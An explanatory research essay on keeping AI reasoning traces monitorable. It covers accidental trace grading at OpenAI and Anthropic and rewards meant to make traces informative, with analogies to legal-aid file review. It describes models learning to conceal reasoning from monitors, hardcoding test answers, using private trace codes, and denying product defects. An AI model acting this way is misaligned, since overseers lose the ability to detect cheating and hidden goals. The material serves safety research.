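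A small preference can still matter if training repeats it often enough, because random differences between grades tend to cancel out while a consistent preference adds up. Redwood Research suggests measuring the effect of the trace as

average difference between the rewards with and without the trace / standard deviation of the reward.

The reviewer estimates that if the trace's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's overall variation, N attempts change the traces about as much as N/10,000 attempts graded only on the trace. A hypothetical run of 100 million attempts would therefore change the traces about as much as 10,000 such attempts. The estimate assumes a simple training algorithm that changes the weights in small steps.

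The monitorability score could also stay constant while the traces lost important information. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts scored by the affected grader, and loses reward only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire but otherwise write as before. The score would not change, because it measures whether a monitor can detect things like hints and cheating, not whether the model sometimes reveals an unwanted goal.

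For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would involve 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The correction weakens the argument but does not settle it, because OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as a commercial secret. Redwood Research thinks that even a tiny fraction of such a run could involve more training than most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

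OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded traces. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the trace sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties. But rare remarks about goals might respond to training at a different speed, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test them directly.

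The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed remarks of this kind. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, but researchers would lose evidence about the model's goals. They could have used that evidence to judge how the model might behave elsewhere and to avoid passing the problem on to later models.

How much this reassures readers also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. The company showed Redwood Research a draft and added information in response to Redwood's questions, but some claims still rest on evidence OpenAI has not released. The reviewer thinks a reader who suspected OpenAI of publishing only favourable results would not be convinced by the case.

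### Checking what the grader sees

Both companies found the errors after the affected training had taken place. Redwood Research proposes two checks that could have found them earlier. In the simpler one, a person reads the exact input that the grader received for 100 randomly chosen attempts and looks for any part of a trace. If p is the share of attempts exposed and n is the number in the sample, the chance that the sample contains at least one exposed attempt is

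1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share exposed | Example | Chance with 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | About 1,500 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 1% | About 30,000 |

A random sample of a hundred attempts would therefore almost certainly have included one affected by Anthropic's largest leak, although the reader would have had to know that a trace should not be there. Rare leaks need a more targeted search. Since Anthropic's main error affected only certain kinds of task, checking a few attempts from every kind would be more efficient than sampling at random. Redwood Research also suggests concentrating on influential parts of training, such as the end.

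The other check needs no human reader. A program takes a finished attempt, changes the trace, leaves everything else alone and grades the attempt again. If c is the original trace and c′ the altered one, the test is whether

R(x, c′, a) − R(x, c, a)

differs from zero. When the grader is a program that always gives the same answer the same score, any difference reveals a leak. A language model may grade the same text differently on two occasions, so the developer has to compare the effect of altering the trace with that normal variation.

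This works well for large effects and less well for small ones. Suppose that seeing the trace raises a grader's score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases, and that its scores otherwise vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The average effect is 0.01 points, and a developer would need about 80,000 pairs of grades for the estimate to be twice its standard error. Reading a single one of the grader's inputs would reveal the leak. The result also depends on how the trace is altered. Rewording it might leave the grade unchanged, while adding a sentence about wanting power could show whether the grader penalizes the remarks that Redwood Research worries about.

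Redwood Research estimates, in what it calls wild speculation, that a few hours of staff time would have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A process that caught most faulty tasks before training might have taken a couple of weeks to set up. Anthropic may have given this low priority because its safety case did not rely heavily on traces.

### Pressure that these checks would miss

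Grading can affect a trace even when the grader has no access to it. Mythos Preview sometimes writes text resembling its private reasoning in its replies to users, where graders can legitimately score it. Anthropic warns that scoring this text could also make the private reasoning more user-friendly, and so less likely to reveal secrets. Claude models seem to put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that this kind of spillover is a bigger reason than the accidents.

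The effects of earlier grading can also pass from one model to the next. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from the transcripts of still earlier ones. That line goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Nobody has measured how much of this effect remains, but correcting the current reward code isn't enough to remove it.

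Redwood Research thinks it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on preventing trace grading, because it considers both spillover and inheritance plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

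## Rewarding what a record lets a reader do

Leaving the trace out of the reward removes one source of distortion, but it does not repair a trace that is already uninformative. A developer could instead keep rewarding the trace, but for something that can't be achieved with stock phrases, such as helping a reader predict what the model will do or continue the model's work. Reviewers of British legal aid files already apply a similar test.

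### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues, who found that compression removes useful reasoning from traces, designed a reward to put that kind of information back. The model makes n attempts at problem x, each with a trace z and an output o. Attempt i earns

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output and p is the probability that the model gives to the output after reading the problem and a trace. The formula compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces in the group. Averaged over many attempts, it estimates the mutual information between trace and output, meaning how much the trace tells a reader about the output that the problem did not.

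Suppose the output is a single token and there are two attempts. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If its probability is 0.5 after both traces, the reward is zero. A sentence such as "I have checked the edge cases" adds nothing to the reward if it fits every attempt equally well. The reward is negative if a trace makes its own output less likely than the other trace does. With probabilities of 0.2 after its own trace and 0.8 after the other, the reward is ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92.

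If every attempt at a problem ends in the same output, a reader can predict that output from the problem alone, so even a perfectly accurate trace earns no reward.

The formula doesn't use any monitor's verdict, so training does not teach the model what a particular monitor misses. Anwar and colleagues also cap the reward within each group, so a model gets no extra reward for improving its most informative traces. This concentrates training on the least informative ones.

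### A constraint against private codes

A model could earn this reward with a code that nobody else can read. For instance, it might open its trace with "First" when it is about to cheat and "To begin" when it is not. The opening would predict the output very well when scored with the model's own probabilities, but a monitor would learn nothing from it.

To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in what the model does after a given trace. The starting model attaches no special meaning to "First", so training could create the code only by changing the outputs that follow the word. The penalty uses the χ² divergence,

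Σ (p − q)² / q,

where q is an output's probability after the trace in the starting model, p is its probability now, and the sum runs over the possible outputs. If training raised the chance of cheating after "First" from 50% to 90%, the divergence would be 0.16/0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.64. In their main programming experiment, the budget for the average divergence was 0.4, and the penalty grew heavier when the model exceeded it. A private code is therefore expensive but not impossible.

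The penalty that Anwar and colleagues chose lets the model write different traces, which can lead to different behaviour. The model can earn more reward by writing a trace that discloses a shortcut or one that leads to honest work. Holding the overall rate of cheating steady would not have the same effect, because the model could cheat as often as before and change only the trace.

### Repairing a model that had learned to conceal

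For the main test, the researchers first created the problem they wanted to fix by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write programs that passed two visible tests while a monitor found nothing suspicious in the trace. The model learned to store the two expected answers in its program, which failed a third, hidden test. They trained this model further with the new reward, which gave no credit for passing tests or avoiding the monitor. For comparison, they trained some copies without the constraint and others with a reward only for longer traces.

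| Training after the model learned to conceal | Trace length (tokens) | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheats the monitor caught | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward with constraint | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward alone | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Length reward | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

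Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17% with the constrained reward, but only to 62% with the length reward, so longer traces explain little of the improvement. Most of it came from the model cheating less often, and the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheats. Without the constraint, the monitor caught more of the cheats but raised five times as many false alarms, and the model wrote fewer than half as many correct programs.

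One problem asked for a function to convert degrees to radians. Before the repair, the trace gave the correct formula, but the program only returned stored answers for 90 and 60 degrees. A repaired model wrote the same kind of program, but stated in its trace that it would check for those two numbers and handle nothing else. On another problem, the monitor missed a case where a repaired model described in its trace how to find the smallest number in a list but wrote a program that only recognised the two test lists.

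Anwar and colleagues checked whether the monitor caught more after the repair because only the obvious cheats were left. They counted only programs that recognised a test input, which made up 97% of the original cheats. The monitor caught 1.4% of these before the repair and 42.4% after.

They also gave the repaired model's traces to the concealing model and had it write the programs. It got 47.6% right, compared with 12.0% when it used its own traces and 48.2% for the repaired model. The concealing model could already write honest programs when given suitable traces, so the repair worked mainly by changing the traces.

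In a test on a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the concealment had a different cause. The model played a customer support agent and had learned from invented documents to hide product defects, and then to hide its reasoning from a monitor. After the repair, it denied known defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. These results average only two training runs, whose denial rates differed by more than 20 percentage points.

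For the compressed models, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score on graduate-level science questions and kept 80% of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. Rewarding length worked about as well here, probably because missing text was the main problem.

The same kind of reward can also help prevent concealment. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues added it to a run that rewarded the model for getting past a monitor. In one task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. Without the information reward, the model wrote a plausible calculation about a melting snowball and then answered −50. With it, the model answered 1/2, the result of its calculation. The trace and answer agreed, but both were wrong, because the correct answer was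 1/5.

### How a model could adapt to the information reward

A model can easily make its trace predict the output by copying the output into it. About 35% of the repaired models' programming traces contained copied passages. Removing those passages lowered the share of cheats caught only slightly, from 37.4% to 35.6%, so copying did not produce the gain.

Anwar and colleagues also tested how much copying the answer would raise the reward. On science questions, a trace containing only the answer scored 102.7 on their scale, the model's ordinary reasoning scored 100.1, and the reasoning with the answer added scored 105.1. These differences are small compared with the margins of error, so the model has little to gain from copying. But full reasoning also has little advantage over a bare answer, which would be little use to a monitor that can already see the output.

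A trace can also reveal the wrong things about an output. If Y is the property that a monitor cares about, such as whether a program cheats, the earlier paper shows that

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The left side is the information that the trace Z gives about the output O to a reader who knows the problem X. It equals the information about cheating plus the information about everything else. A model could raise this total by describing its program's layout and variable names without revealing that the program contains stored answers. The paper also proves that reading the trace can improve a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). If the trace carries 0.02 units of information about cheating, even a perfect monitor gains at most 20 percentage points.

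A trace can score well on this reward without reporting what caused the output, because a rationalisation written after the model has settled on its answer can predict that answer just as well. The reward also doesn't encourage a model to mention a goal that has no effect on its output, so it would not restore the rare remarks about power that Redwood Research worries about losing.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can rule out a model learning to write traces that look monitorable while keeping the ability to conceal. They also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. The method also requires extra computation, because the model has to score every output after every trace in its group. Eight attempts require 64 scores and sixteen require 256, and agents that take many steps would need even more computation.

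### Reasoning that other models can continue

Anwar and colleagues use the model's own probabilities to judge its traces, so they need a defence against private codes. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses different models as readers, in a method called REMUL. A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. The researchers cut the trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each partial trace to three "listener" models, which continue the reasoning and answer the question without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the same answer, up to nine points. An opening that would suit any answer should lead the listeners to different answers.

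The reward requires only that the listeners agree with the speaker, who may be wrong. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B with this reward alone, its accuracy fell. Combining it with a reward for correct answers in a single score didn't solve the problem, because the two rewards interfered with each other. REMUL therefore trains the model on the correct answers in a separate second step, without grading the text of the trace.

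The table gives averages over four sets of reasoning questions. The hint column shows how often the model credited a hint that had changed its answer. For the last column, the researchers cut the trace short and made the model answer. A score nearer 1 means the model needed more of its trace to answer correctly.

| Training | Accuracy | Hints credited | Reliance on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 |
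| Listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 |
| Listeners and correct answers in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 |
| Crediting hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 |

REMUL improved all three measures, but only slightly. One of the four question sets has only 120 questions, so its gain of 2.6 points in crediting hints is about three answers at most. The researchers also identified credited hints only by searching for certain words.

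The most useful comparison is with the model rewarded for crediting hints. It credited them far more often than any other version but relied on its traces less than the untrained model did, even though crediting a hint usually accompanies honest reasoning. Rewarding what the trace let other models do improved both crediting and reliance.

When all three listeners were copies of the speaker, accuracy held up but most of the gain in crediting hints disappeared. When one listener was picked at random each time, accuracy dropped slightly below the untrained model's. It may be easier to train a speaker to fit one listener's habits than those of three different listeners.

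A speaker could also adapt by stating its answer in the first quarter of the trace, where every listener would see it. That should have reduced its reliance on the rest of the trace, so the higher average score suggests that this was not the main effect. The speaker might also favour answers that the listeners would have chosen anyway. A common mistake can earn all nine points, while a correct but unusual argument may earn few, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

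The trained speaker also expressed fewer second thoughts. On the hardest general reasoning questions, phrases such as "wait" fell from 4.37 to 3.70 per trace. Sivakumaran and colleagues interpret the drop as clearer reasoning, and they may be largely right. But Boppana and colleagues found that such phrases mostly accompany real uncertainty, so a trace that is easier to follow could also show less of the model's uncertainty. REMUL's other main drawback is that it runs the listeners up to nine times for each attempt, though only during training.

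### Expert review of whole legal files

Legal aid audits in England and Wales used to check for particular items in a file, but now assess whether another lawyer could use it. In the 1990s, officials audited legal aid lawyers with checklists called transaction criteria. According to *Peer review*, a Legal Action Group handbook chapter, these showed whether a lawyer had collected the right information and followed recommended steps, but not whether the advice was good. A contributor to the Law Gazette feared that firms could qualify by having untrained staff tick boxes and send standard letters. The Independent reported a complaint that the checklist for bail applications was "skimpy" because it had no item for recording a client's ties to the local community.

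Experienced lawyers now read the files instead. The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) sets out the procedure. A computer draws a random sample of a firm's closed cases, and the firm can't choose or substitute files. A reviewer who practises in the same area of law reads 12 complete files and rates the firm from 1 (excellence) to 5 (failure in performance). The reviewer uses published criteria but no formula, and good work on one file doesn't necessarily make up for poor work on another. A rating of 4 or 5 breaches the firm's contract.

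Reviewers check whether another caseworker could use the file to take over the case and understand what has happened and what should happen next, which the handbook calls the "pick up test". This resembles REMUL's test, except that the reviewer also judges whether the advice was right. A standard letter covering every kind of eviction gives little help to a lawyer taking over one tenant's case, and the handbook warns that it would not impress a reviewer.

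The main drawback is that a review can take up to 14 hours of expert time, including the report, or about 70 minutes per file. Sherr and Paterson, in *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance*, also expect reviews to put more pressure on lawyers to keep better files, which takes time they could spend on clients.

Expert judgement also varies. In Scotland, which has a similar scheme, two reviewers marking the same file gave it the same overall score in about two-thirds of cases and agreed on whether it passed in over 85%. Chance could explain most of the agreement on passing, because reviewers failed about 10% of files, and two people who each failed 10% at random would agree 82% of the time.

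In a Scottish pilot on criminal cases, two reviewers disagreed early on about how to mark items that a file did not mention. One marked them as impossible to assess. The other passed them if nothing suggested a problem and nothing in the case depended on them. They settled on a more lenient approach for criminal work, where lawyers tend to write less down. Stricter marking would have encouraged lawyers to write more without necessarily improving their work for the client.

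Lawyers have already adapted to having their files reviewed. The Law Society of Scotland's *Approval of our peers* tells them to print any electronic evidence and add it to the file before sending it for review. The handbook recommends confirming the client's instructions and the lawyer's advice in writing, which helps the client or a new lawyer if the letter reflects a real conversation. Firms in England and Wales may not amend files once the agency has asked for them, which also helps because it stops them from filling gaps at the last minute.

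A dishonest lawyer could still write a convincing note of advice that nobody gave. This would take more effort than ticking a box, because the note would have to fit the letters, the court papers and the rest of the case, but the reviewer has no recording to check it against. Sherr and Paterson report how reviewers scored files, not how accurate the files were. Expert review is therefore a better test of whether a file is useful than of whether it is true.

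### Checking the record against the event

The people who designed legal aid review considered watching lawyers at work. Sherr and Paterson explain that courts often postpone hearings, so an observer may have nothing to assess. They add that sitting in on a client's interview is intrusive and may need consent. Judges were not keen on assessing the lawyers who appeared before them.

Researchers have also used model clients, actors who take the same invented problem to different lawyers. Firms in England and Wales that wanted a legal aid contract had to agree to unannounced visits from them. An actor knows what the lawyer asked and advised, so a reviewer could compare the actor's account with the file. But an actor can test only some parts of the service, and can't take an invented dispute through a real court.

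For doctors, the equivalent check is to compare notes with observers' accounts, as Berdahl and colleagues did, or with recordings in random audits, as Dai and colleagues propose. Such checks make inventing entries risky even if the reviewer reads few notes. If a clinic compared 2% of notes with recordings, a doctor who invented questions in 100 notes would have an 87% chance of having at least one of those notes checked. Audio would be better for checking questions than silent examinations, such as a look into the ears.

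A doctor could respond by writing less or by asking the questions. If the fee still depended on covering ten body systems, the doctor might rush through all ten for the recording. The note would then be accurate, but the questions would waste the patient's time, like the unnecessary tasks that lawyers in Ross's survey admitted to doing. So checking accuracy doesn't correct a payment rule that rewards the wrong work. Recordings also have to be stored securely, and some patients may say less when they know someone could listen later.

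### Private notes and reviewed records

The law sometimes lets professionals keep a private record apart from the one reviewers see. Under US federal privacy rules, a therapist can keep psychotherapy notes, which analyse what a patient said in a session, separate from the medical record. An insurer generally needs the patient's authorisation to see these notes and can't make payment depend on getting it. The diagnosis, the treatment plan and the patient's progress don't count as psychotherapy notes, so a therapist can't use the protection to withhold everything the insurer needs.

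Lawyers' working papers have a similar protection. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the US Supreme Court limited an opponent's access to the notes a lawyer makes while preparing a case. The Court reasoned that lawyers who expected an opponent to read their notes would leave much of their thinking unwritten, which would make the notes less useful for their own work.

Neither protection makes the reviewed record more accurate. A professional can put doubts and awkward facts in the private notes and a safe account in the official one. Reviewers then see less of the reasoning, and the next clinician may miss something important. Keeping two records also takes more time.

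Developers who leave the trace out of the reward create a similar separation, but they can still read the private record. The separation is also less complete than a therapist's, because the same model writes the trace and the answer, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that grading the answers can still change the traces.
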